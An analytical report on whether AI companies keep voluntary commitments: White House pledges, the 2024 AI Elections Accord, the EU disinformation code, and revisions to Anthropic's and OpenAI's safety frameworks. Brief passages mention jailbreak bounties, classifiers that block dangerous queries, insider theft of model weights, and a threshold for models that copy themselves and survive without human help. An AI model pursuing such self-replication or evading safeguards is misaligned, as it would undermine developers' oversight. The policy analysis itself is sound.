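At the end of 2024, the reports already had gaps. All 16 signatories described their models' abilities and all except Apple listed inappropriate uses, but OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, earned no point for reporting limitations or appropriate uses. A company can also publish a report on time after rushing its tests. OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week, according to a 2024 Washington Post article cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party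 before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Biden was still president then, so the change of administration would not necessarily explain rushed testing in 2025.

Anthropic's description of when it publishes model reports became narrower. In November 2024 it said it published a model card or an addendum "with each new model release". Elsewhere on the same page it said it did so only for each new model family, a group of related models released under one name. The August 2025 and July 2026 versions mention only families. Anthropic may have been correcting an inconsistency, but the later wording would allow it to add a model to an existing family without a new report.

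In one respect, Anthropic promised more than the July 2023 White House pledge, which does not require regular reports between launches. By July 2026 it was publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, with a judgement on whether to continue developing and releasing its models and a review by outsiders. Anthropic now publishes its safety framework partly to comply with California law, and it attributes its public reporting to the G7 code and two pledges from Seoul. All of these came after the White House pledge, so Anthropic might well have kept reporting without it.

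### Bug bounties

A *bug bounty* is a reward for outsiders who report a flaw. Software companies offered them for security holes long before the pledge. The signatories promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems, or to add those systems to existing programmes.

In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed, Transformer reported that OpenAI's reward programme for reported flaws excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met the commitment but left out *jailbreaks*, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Such programmes could reward someone for finding a hole in the login page but might pay nothing for finding a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said the commitment was so vague that even a programme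 excluding many model problems "arguably complies".

By December, Wang and colleagues had given the signatories 11 of 32 possible points for this commitment. Eight companies scored zero, and the totals imply that only three met both indicators. The researchers found the low scores surprising, since a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise its rewards.

Anthropic's bounties have continued, at least on paper, but the description has changed:

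| Version of the page | What the bounties cover |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Model safety issues; security vulnerabilities |
| August 2025 | Vulnerabilities in models; security vulnerabilities |
| July 2026 | Vulnerabilities in classifier systems; security vulnerabilities |

The classifiers are separate programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Someone who gets a forbidden question past them has found a flaw in the classifier, not in the model itself. A flaw in the model would be, for example, giving worse advice to women. The 2024 description could include such flaws, but the 2026 one does not mention them. Anthropic introduces its recent list with "including", so it may have other programmes, and it accepts reports of safety problems by email without promising a reward. A yes-or-no indicator would show no change between 2024 and 2026.

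The recent wording suggests that Anthropic's own needs now shape its bounty programme. The company relies on classifiers to enforce its rules for users, and paying people to attack those classifiers is a sensible way to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic would have this reason to offer bounties even if the White House had never asked for them.

### Marking AI-generated content

Marking AI-generated content had the highest average score of any commitment in the baseline, at 92%, but companies with nothing to mark inflated it. The eight signatories that made audio or image models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only one of them to score zero.

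Most of the eight were following an industry standard as well as a pledge. Six sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a way of attaching a record of origin to a picture or recording. A company that has built this standard into its products has a practical reason to keep using it under any president, because removing it would take work and could break compatibility with other firms' software. Because of the shared standard, marking probably depends less on the White House than an internal research programme would.

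Anthropic had little to mark in 2024, when its model Claude produced only text. By July 2026 Claude could also speak. The commitment to mark AI-generated content covers audio, but the signatories excluded sound that is easy to recognise as AI-generated, such as the default voices of AI assistants. Anthropic could therefore leave Claude's standard voice unmarked and still keep the commitment.

Anthropic's explanation did change, though. In 2024 and 2025 it said only that it was following technical developments in watermarking, which hides a signal in content to show where it came from. In July 2026 it added that it was preparing to comply with "applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". If Anthropic starts to watermark Claude's output, the law will be a better explanation than the pledge, which exempted ordinary assistant voices and never covered text.

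## What do companies do when a pledge expires or comes under legal oversight?

The White House commitments never clearly ended, so researchers have no obvious date for comparing company behavior before and after. Two other pledges changed status at a known time. The AI Elections Accord covered the 2024 elections, and several of its largest signatories announced similar or broader measures for the November 2026 US midterms. The European Union's code on disinformation gained legal weight in July 2025. About six months earlier, the companies behind 11 online services had cut the measures they subscribed to by 31%, though they had never properly carried out some of those they dropped.

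### What the accord promised

Technology companies launched the accord at a security conference in Munich in February 2024. Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 of them, from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the chip designer Arm and ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices. Their target was deceptive AI election content, such as a faked recording of a candidate. In shortened form, they promised to:

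1. develop tools, such as watermarks, that help to prevent deceptive content or show where content came from;
2. assess their AI models for election risks;
3. detect deceptive content on their platforms;
4. respond to it, for example with labels;
5. share tools and good practice with other companies;
6. tell the public about their policies and actions;
7. work with civil society and outside experts;
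8. educate the public about AI-generated election content.

The full title was the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, so the pledge expired when those elections were over. In letters to technology companies in March 2026, Warner (2026), a Democratic senator, still counted the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media ahead of the midterms. But he also asked the companies for new public commitments, which suggests it was unclear whether the old ones still applied.

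### What companies reported for 2024

The best baseline is *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an evaluation by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. It used three sets of company statements: replies to an earlier letter from Warner in May 2024, progress updates on the accord's website that September, and answers to the institute's questions in December. For each commitment, the evaluators rated a company's statement as "met", "partially met" or "not met", or marked the commitment as not applicable. For example, they did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

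The evaluators accepted what companies wrote without checking it. They also gave the same "not met" rating to companies that had done nothing and companies that had not replied. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which explains the method, missing reports accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the institute in December.

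Google's ratings show how much depended on the wording. In its progress update, Google wrote that it supported media literacy efforts, and the evaluators rated its public education commitment as partially met. In its reply to Warner, Google listed election information panels and €25 million of funding, and the evaluators rated the same commitment as met. The higher rating does not necessarily mean that Google had done more.

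The final scores can't show whether companies stopped doing something during 2024, because the evaluators kept each company's best rating from the three rounds. In its detailed scoring, the Brennan Center rated Amazon's commitment to detect deceptive content as "met" based on the company's reply to Warner. Amazon did not address the subject in December, but its final rating was still "met". Amazon may well have continued its detection work, but its rating would be the same if it had stopped.

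### What companies planned for 2026

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all published plans for the midterms. Microsoft had no updated statement by 10 June 2026, according to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. The table compares what five signatories described for the two elections:

| Company | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Redirected election questions to official sources; banned campaign uses; tested models for election misuse | Banners linking to a non-profit's voting information; similar bans; tests that include AI agents running campaigns |
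| OpenAI | Helped users to find reliable voting information; began regular reports on misuse | Voting information and live results from outside partners; hidden watermarks on images; continued reports |
| Google | Election information panels; funding for media literacy | Links to official sources; watermarks; a tool that helps politicians find their likeness on YouTube |
| ElevenLabs | Blocked imitations of active candidates' voices; offered a detector for its own audio | Election policies and some safeguards |
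| Microsoft | Work on content provenance, threat analysis and election infrastructure | No updated statement by 10 June |

At least on paper, Anthropic and OpenAI kept most of their measures and added others. OpenAI also put some of its plans into effect. In an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now gave voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with election officials. ChatGPT had also started to produce cartoon-like pictures instead of realistic ones when users asked for scenes of election interference. OpenAI describes its 2026 work as building on "the foundation we laid in 2024" and does not name the accord, so it may have continued its earlier practices without even a renamed pledge.

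Some measures changed in ways that a yes-or-no comparison would not show. Bernard found that OpenAI's formal policy banned any use for political campaigning, but its midterm statement prohibits only "scaled campaign messaging" and lets campaigns use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it redirected people who asked about elections, while its 2026 banners appear alongside the chatbot's own answer. Google's Gemini also answers election questions now, although Google's default search page still leaves out AI-generated answers to them.

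Google's and Meta's statements have gaps where the accord was most specific about AI. Google does not discuss safeguards against people using Gemini or its image and video generators to make deceptive content. Meta describes labels for AI-generated advertisements and extra account security for public figures, but no protections in its own chatbot or its Llama models. Both companies may have safeguards that their statements don't mention. Llama's terms of use, for instance, prohibit creating disinformation.

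Microsoft's silence is equally hard to interpret. Bernard points out that several companies published important election statements late in 2024, so June may have been too early to judge. Content provenance is also part of Microsoft's general work with other companies, and Microsoft could continue that work without making an election announcement.

xAI and Perplexity, which did not sign the accord, provide a rough comparison. xAI had no clear election policies in June, and its chatbot would endorse candidates. Perplexity had opened an election information hub in November 2024, with data from the same two providers that OpenAI now uses, but the hub was inactive in June 2026. That may only mean that Perplexity runs it close to elections. Its 2024 hub also shows that a company could adopt this kind of measure without joining the accord. Two companies are too few to show whether signing made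 a difference.

### How chatbots answered voters' questions

Tests of chatbots are the closest thing to independent evidence about the 2026 measures. Several signatories promised to give voters reliable information, and the tests show how well their products did so. The tests don't measure compliance with the accord, which was about people using AI to deceive voters, not chatbots giving wrong answers by mistake.

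Chatbots' answers had improved on some election questions. Fortune (2024) reported that in a test just before the accord, four of five chatbots wrongly said Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state has allowed election-day registration since 2019. A later study by the States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI-generated answers from late 2025 and early 2026. According to CyberScoop, two models' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Their answers were still often incomplete, and ChatGPT left candidates off its lists for governor primaries 88.9% of the time.

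Other tests found many more errors, partly because they asked different questions and graded the answers differently:

- A study by Forum AI included xAI's Grok as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error.
- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by a research group that studies disinformation, judged 29% of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were merely incomplete or unclear, and ISD considered 12% of all the answers capable of misleading voters.
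- The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every American county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report that the chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time.

The Post's test is the most useful for judging the companies' new partnerships. Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships did not prevent significant errors. For a Missouri address, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that did not exist, and for a Wyoming address, Claude listed local politicians as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to have used AI.

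OpenAI could have carried out its plan fully and still got this result. Its partner supplied registration rules, deadlines and polling places, while the Post asked about races and candidates. OpenAI also did not announce that the service was live until 20 October, so any guide that ChatGPT wrote before the launch would have lacked this information. If the companies had refused to answer election questions, their chatbots would have made fewer mistakes, though voters might have found them less useful. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as answering such questions more freely in 2026. A company can therefore keep or even expand a measure while the total number of misleading answers grows.

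### How the EU code gained legal weight

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, and a stronger version took effect in 2022. It mainly covers social networks, search engines and online advertising, but it also includes commitments on deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Companies choose which measures each of their services will follow. Microsoft, for example, can sign up Bing for one measure and LinkedIn for another, and can withdraw from either measure without leaving the code.

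On 1 July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check each year whether the largest services keep the commitments they have chosen. Regulators also use the code as a benchmark when judging whether those services have done enough about disinformation. A service that declines a commitment may have to show that its own approach works at least as well.

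This change gave companies a reason to reconsider their promises. Breaking one had previously brought little except bad publicity, but auditors were now going to check whether companies complied. A company that expected to fail could either improve its practice or withdraw the promise. The European Commission published the companies' new choices of commitments on 22 January 2025, and Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* reported withdrawals by Google, YouTube and LinkedIn.

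Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that had signed the code itself, counted the changes. One unit in its count is one service signed up to one measure, so if YouTube and Facebook both subscribe to the same measure, that makes two. With 132 measures and 11 services, the maximum is 1,452, though some measures are irrelevant to some services. These are the results in Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments*:

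| Subject | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Other advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Help for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Manipulation of services, such as fake accounts | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running the code: monitoring, transparency centre and task force | 365 | 313 | −14% |
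| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Promises about disinformation itself fell by a larger percentage than the total. More than half of the remaining subscriptions are about running the code, for example by reporting to a shared website. Excluding subscriptions of this type, the number fell 44%, from 490 to 273.

The 2022 total is probably ten too high. Democracy Reporting International first credited Google's advertising service with 23 measures on monitoring, but the monitoring chapter has only 13. Its later report, *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, corrects this. The later figures for the 11 services add up to 845 measures in 2022 and 581 in 2025, still a fall of 31%.

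### Who withdrew, and why

Microsoft made the deepest cuts. Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft's advertising service each dropped at least half of their measures, including all the fact-checking measures that Bing and LinkedIn had signed. LinkedIn argued that fact-checking was not proportionate to its risk. Yet its 2024 risk assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as high and listed working with outside fact-checkers as one of the ways it reduced that risk.

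LinkedIn also mentioned "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. This supports the idea that the prospect of audits led to some withdrawals. Democracy Reporting International finds LinkedIn's argument weak, because the code's measures are more specific than the law that auditors would otherwise have to apply.

Google withdrew YouTube and Google Search from all the fact-checking measures, saying the measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for its services. It said users had other ways to check whether information was accurate, but did not name them. Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures and warned that it might review them. TikTok kept some, provided that similar services did the same.

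Subscriptions to measures on political advertising fell mainly because TikTok and Google's advertising service each dropped all 24 of theirs, which accounts for 48 of the 58 lost subscriptions. Both argued that the measures no longer applied, because TikTok bans political advertisements and Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop accepting them in the EU. Among the other services, subscriptions fell from 57 to 47, or by about 18%.

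But a company that bans political advertisements still has to find and remove them. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania, so some of the dropped measures, such as agreeing on what counts as a political advertisement, would still have been useful. TikTok said it would still try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

Several withdrawals directly concerned AI. Bing dropped commitments on malicious deepfakes and on reporting its policies against manipulation with AI-generated content. LinkedIn left a commitment to help users check where digital content came from, less than a year after signing the elections accord, which had a similar aim. LinkedIn objected that it would have to develop its own technology instead of using an existing industry standard. Democracy Reporting International disputes that the code requires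 this. If LinkedIn uses the standard anyway, it is continuing the practice despite withdrawing from the commitment.

### Had companies kept the promises they dropped?

Part of the fall came from platforms dropping commitments they were not fully carrying out. The clearest case is a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to sensitive data. All the platforms dropped it in 2025. Researchers from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, had already rated Meta, Microsoft and Google "low" on it for the first half of 2024, and TikTok "partial". According to the code's Transparency Centre, all the platforms also left a measure to build a shared collection of fact-checks, though the collection was still only a proposal.

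Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, set out EDMO's ratings. For fact-checking, they can be compared with what each service did a few months later:

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Parent company's rating on cooperation, use of fact-checks and access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 11 | 0 | Low, low, low |
| YouTube | 11 | 0 | High, high, low |
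| Google Search | 9 | 0 | High, high, low |
| Facebook | 11 | 9 | Partial, partial, low |
| TikTok | 11 | 8 | Partial, partial, partial |

Google dropped everything, even though it had the best ratings on two of the three commitments. This suggests that companies did not only delete promises they were not keeping, since the lowest-rated companies should then have made the largest cuts. Microsoft does fit that pattern.

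Google's advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), a later article about the same commitments, rates Google only "partial" on cooperation and on the use of fact-checks, with much the same notes as before. Even with these ratings, Google would be level with Meta and TikTok, which kept most of their measures. The ratings also depend heavily on how fully companies described their work. Botan also surveyed fact-checkers, but the survey covered only four agreements with Google Search and two with YouTube, compared with 18 with Facebook.

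The ratings combine YouTube with Google Search, which may hide a difference between them. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which represents the affected fact-checkers, reviewed the platforms' reports on the second half of 2024. According to its review, *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking, so it had probably done little to carry out its 11 measures. Google Search, however, had shown fact-checks in its results. Google dropped the commitment in January 2025 and had removed the feature by September. This is the best evidence that a practice ended after a company withdrew its promise, although Google might have removed the feature for other reasons.

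Bing is a partial counterexample. It withdrew from the same commitments, but EFCSN still described it as relying on the data format fact-checkers use to label their articles for search engines. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot apparently did not use that data.

Political advertising is an exception to the idea that companies changed their written commitments to match what they were already doing. Nine academics reviewed the first reports under the 2022 code and found 55% of the requested descriptions missing or incomplete, The Journal reported. They graded only the political advertising chapter "adequate". Companies later made their second-deepest cuts to that chapter, mostly because they had left the political advertising business or planned to.

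Legal oversight may have had the opposite effect on Meta, discouraging it from dropping fact-checking in the EU. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. By September 2026, it was testing the same system in 16 Latin American countries, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). In the EU, Facebook kept nine of its 11 fact-checking measures. However, Meta may also have been introducing the change one region at a time.

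### The first reports under the new code

The platforms published their first reports under the code of conduct in March 2026, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) describes the reports' chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine, and their data on how companies carried out their measures. The announcement also calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for complying with the law.

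These reports are a poor way to track the dropped practices, because companies report on the measures they still subscribe to. If LinkedIn stopped working with its one European fact-checking partner, it would no longer have a fact-checking commitment to report on. A company's record could seem to improve after it withdrew from its weakest commitments. EFCSN objects that some platforms present their membership of the code as evidence of legal compliance after leaving large parts of it.

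Critics also doubt that legal recognition has made the remaining promises much stronger. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, argued in July that the code still lacks a proper way to hold platforms accountable and does not define success. A platform can report how many posts it labelled without showing that fewer people believed or shared them. Botan's survey similarly found that fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people.

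Independent audits should provide better evidence than the companies' own reports. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* puts the disinformation code in the third round of audits, which covers 2025–2026. But Google Search no longer subscribes to the fact-checking chapter, so the auditors will have no commitment to check the removal of its fact-checking feature against.

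## When an AI developer rewrites its safety policy, do its safeguards change?

Companies have mostly kept the safeguards they were already using. When Anthropic rewrote its entire policy in February 2026, it kept its existing protections but withdrew promises about stronger ones it had not yet built. OpenAI's 2025 revision is a partial exception, because the company stopped rating its models' ability to persuade once its policy no longer covered it. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which did not let evaluators work inside their offices until late 2026.

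### How a frontier safety policy works

Frontier safety policies consist mainly of if-then promises. The "if" is a *capability threshold*, a dangerous ability that a future model might have. The developer tests its models for that ability and promises particular safeguards for any model that has it. A complete policy also covers what the developer will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. The company requires protections for such a model called *ASL-3* (AI Safety Level 3), including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and security controls against the theft of model weights. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic had to delay a release or stop training more powerful models if it could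 not provide the protections in time.

Tests do not always show clearly whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a model that passes might still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results. Anthropic responded by applying its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Another company could decide from similar results that its model had not reached the threshold.

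### Anthropic's nine versions

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed rules for testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
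| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff sure to see unredacted risk reports |

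Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. The company keeps old versions online, most with a marked-up comparison, and each new version includes a log of changes going back to 2023, so readers can date a change in the text to the day. Dating a change in the safeguards is harder, but Anthropic has published enough about two of its revisions to compare changes in the text with changes in the safeguards.

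### Three days late

Anthropic's first safety policy required new tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. On the same day, it published version 2.0 of the policy, which extended the interval to six months, so the late round would have met the new deadline.

The company said that a three-month cycle made its teams test often rather than well, and that they had used the three extra days to improve the tests. This is plausible, because a badly run test can miss a dangerous ability. But if the teams only needed more time to finish, the company could have added a week or two. Doubling the interval to six months also allowed a model to go longer between full assessments while engineers kept improving it.

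Anthropic disclosed three more shortfalls. Its staff had replaced some of the tasks the policy named for testing whether a model could work on its own, without first amending the policy. Some tests lacked standard techniques for getting a model to do its best, such as counting the best of several attempts. In one subject, Anthropic could not tell from the tests whether the model was still below the threshold by the policy's safety margin, a factor of six.

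In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the policy. It extended the interval, clarified the rule on replacing tasks and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. For the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps. The company judged that none of the shortfalls had put the safety of its models at much risk, and outsiders would probably never have learned of them if it had not disclosed them. Surveys of compliance would still miss this way of ending decoupling, because a company that closes the gap between policy and practice complies afterwards whether it improved the practice or made the policy less demanding.

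Version 2.0 also relaxed a threshold. The first policy would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 required only further evaluation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it originally had in mind, did not justify those stronger safeguards.

### The insider exclusion

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the standard's security requirements.

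Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard would now exclude an engineer skilled enough to get around the company's controls and sell the model weights, even without a foreign government's help. Anthropic still promised controls against less capable insiders.

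The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. The company feared that many people would get access to an unprotected model. It thought a jailbreak that worked on any question was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the model.

Anthropic's staff had apparently never agreed on what the standard required. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that some thought they were trying to stop even expert employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, calls the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available and thinks the company probably met the lower one. If the earlier text did require the stricter protection, Anthropic probably failed to meet it at launch.

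No safeguard lapsed in this case, because the standard had not been in use before. The revision changed how much protection Anthropic had to finish by 22 May, which a persistence rate would not capture. Anthropic did tighten its security for the launch, including by limiting how much data could leave its systems, and Karnofsky credits the policy with making the whole company work on security.

Some critics doubted that Anthropic met even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard still covered corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Outsiders cannot settle a dispute like this from published documents.

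Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In version 2.1 of the policy, issued seven weeks before it released its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. By then it had described the abilities that would call for stronger protection, but it had not fully worked out that protection. The policy's changelog records the decision, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only a new promise to reconsider the thresholds from time to time.

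### What changed in version 3.0

| Subject | Up to version 2.2 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Pausing if safeguards fall short | Implied commitment | Dropped, apart from some conditional promises |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Anthropic's own future standard | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Written case that risks are under control once AI can do a junior researcher's job | Required | Dropped; a similar recommendation applies at a higher threshold |
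| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Overall assessment of risk, including some unreleased models | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | No public list of goals | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates |

Anthropic also kept a senior officer in charge of the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures.

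The argument since then has mostly been about the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.4, the company promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If several companies are level and a rival lacks strong safeguards, Anthropic promises no delay, although it "would strongly consider pausing".

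The earlier promise had exceptions too. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit how high the risk was and press the US government to act.

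Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because it thought the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought some of the later safeguards could not yet be achieved. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

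Another of Karnofsky's reasons is that he felt the old policy put pressure on the people assessing risk. If they reported that a model had crossed a high risk threshold, the policy would have demanded protections that Anthropic could provide only by halting development, possibly for years. The evidence was usually vague enough to support a more convenient answer.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research institute GovAI, give the rewrite a mixed verdict. They disliked it at first, mainly because a company without a pause commitment is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They think it is better to admit the limits of a promise than to retain one the company would not honour, and they stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. But the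 company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and competitors could copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

The critics' complaint is mainly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also thinks the exceptions in the old policy are a poor defence, because they allowed Anthropic to respond to a careless rival that had got there first, whereas the company is now willing to be first itself.

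The two sides also agree on some points. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and supports abandoning it, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break a rule. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. By February 2026 Anthropic had never had to pause under the policy, so no one can say whether the practice of pausing continued after the rewrite.

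### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic has carried out at least part of what it added. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how it treats unreleased models. It has also met some of the goals in its Roadmap, including building an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months before the target date. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

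The company sets these goals and judges whether it has met them. It has said that they are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't meet it. Readers can use the archive of former goals to compare the original wording and target date with what the company later says it achieved.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. That threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI itself improves. The company based this determination on its general rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

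Under the old policy, a similar threshold would have called for security against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve soon without pausing. The company would have had to halt, invoke its exception for cases where competitors are careless, or change the rule. Under version 3.4, it has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse detailed logs of its AI development, and publish what it finds. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. It is unclear whether a finding about future models would trigger that review.

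Anthropic still delayed its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining the model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens already moved.

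So Anthropic slowed down nine months after it removed the promise to do so. This is the best evidence that a safeguard can depend on something other than the written policy, but it is modest evidence. Six weeks is short compared with the years Karnofsky had in mind, and only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. The company was also under pressure from former employees and protesters, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Whether six weeks counts as extended is a matter of opinion, although Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

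Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is not in version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, so the company could end it without revising the policy, and the change would not appear in the policy's log.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models for four kinds of risk: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and left it to other rules, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

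In its December 2024 safety report on the model o1, OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as medium. In its report on o3, published the day after the revision, it assessed the model only against the remaining categories, which no longer included persuasion. OpenAI may have continued some of its research on persuasion, but it no longer gave each new model a persuasion rating that could delay its launch.

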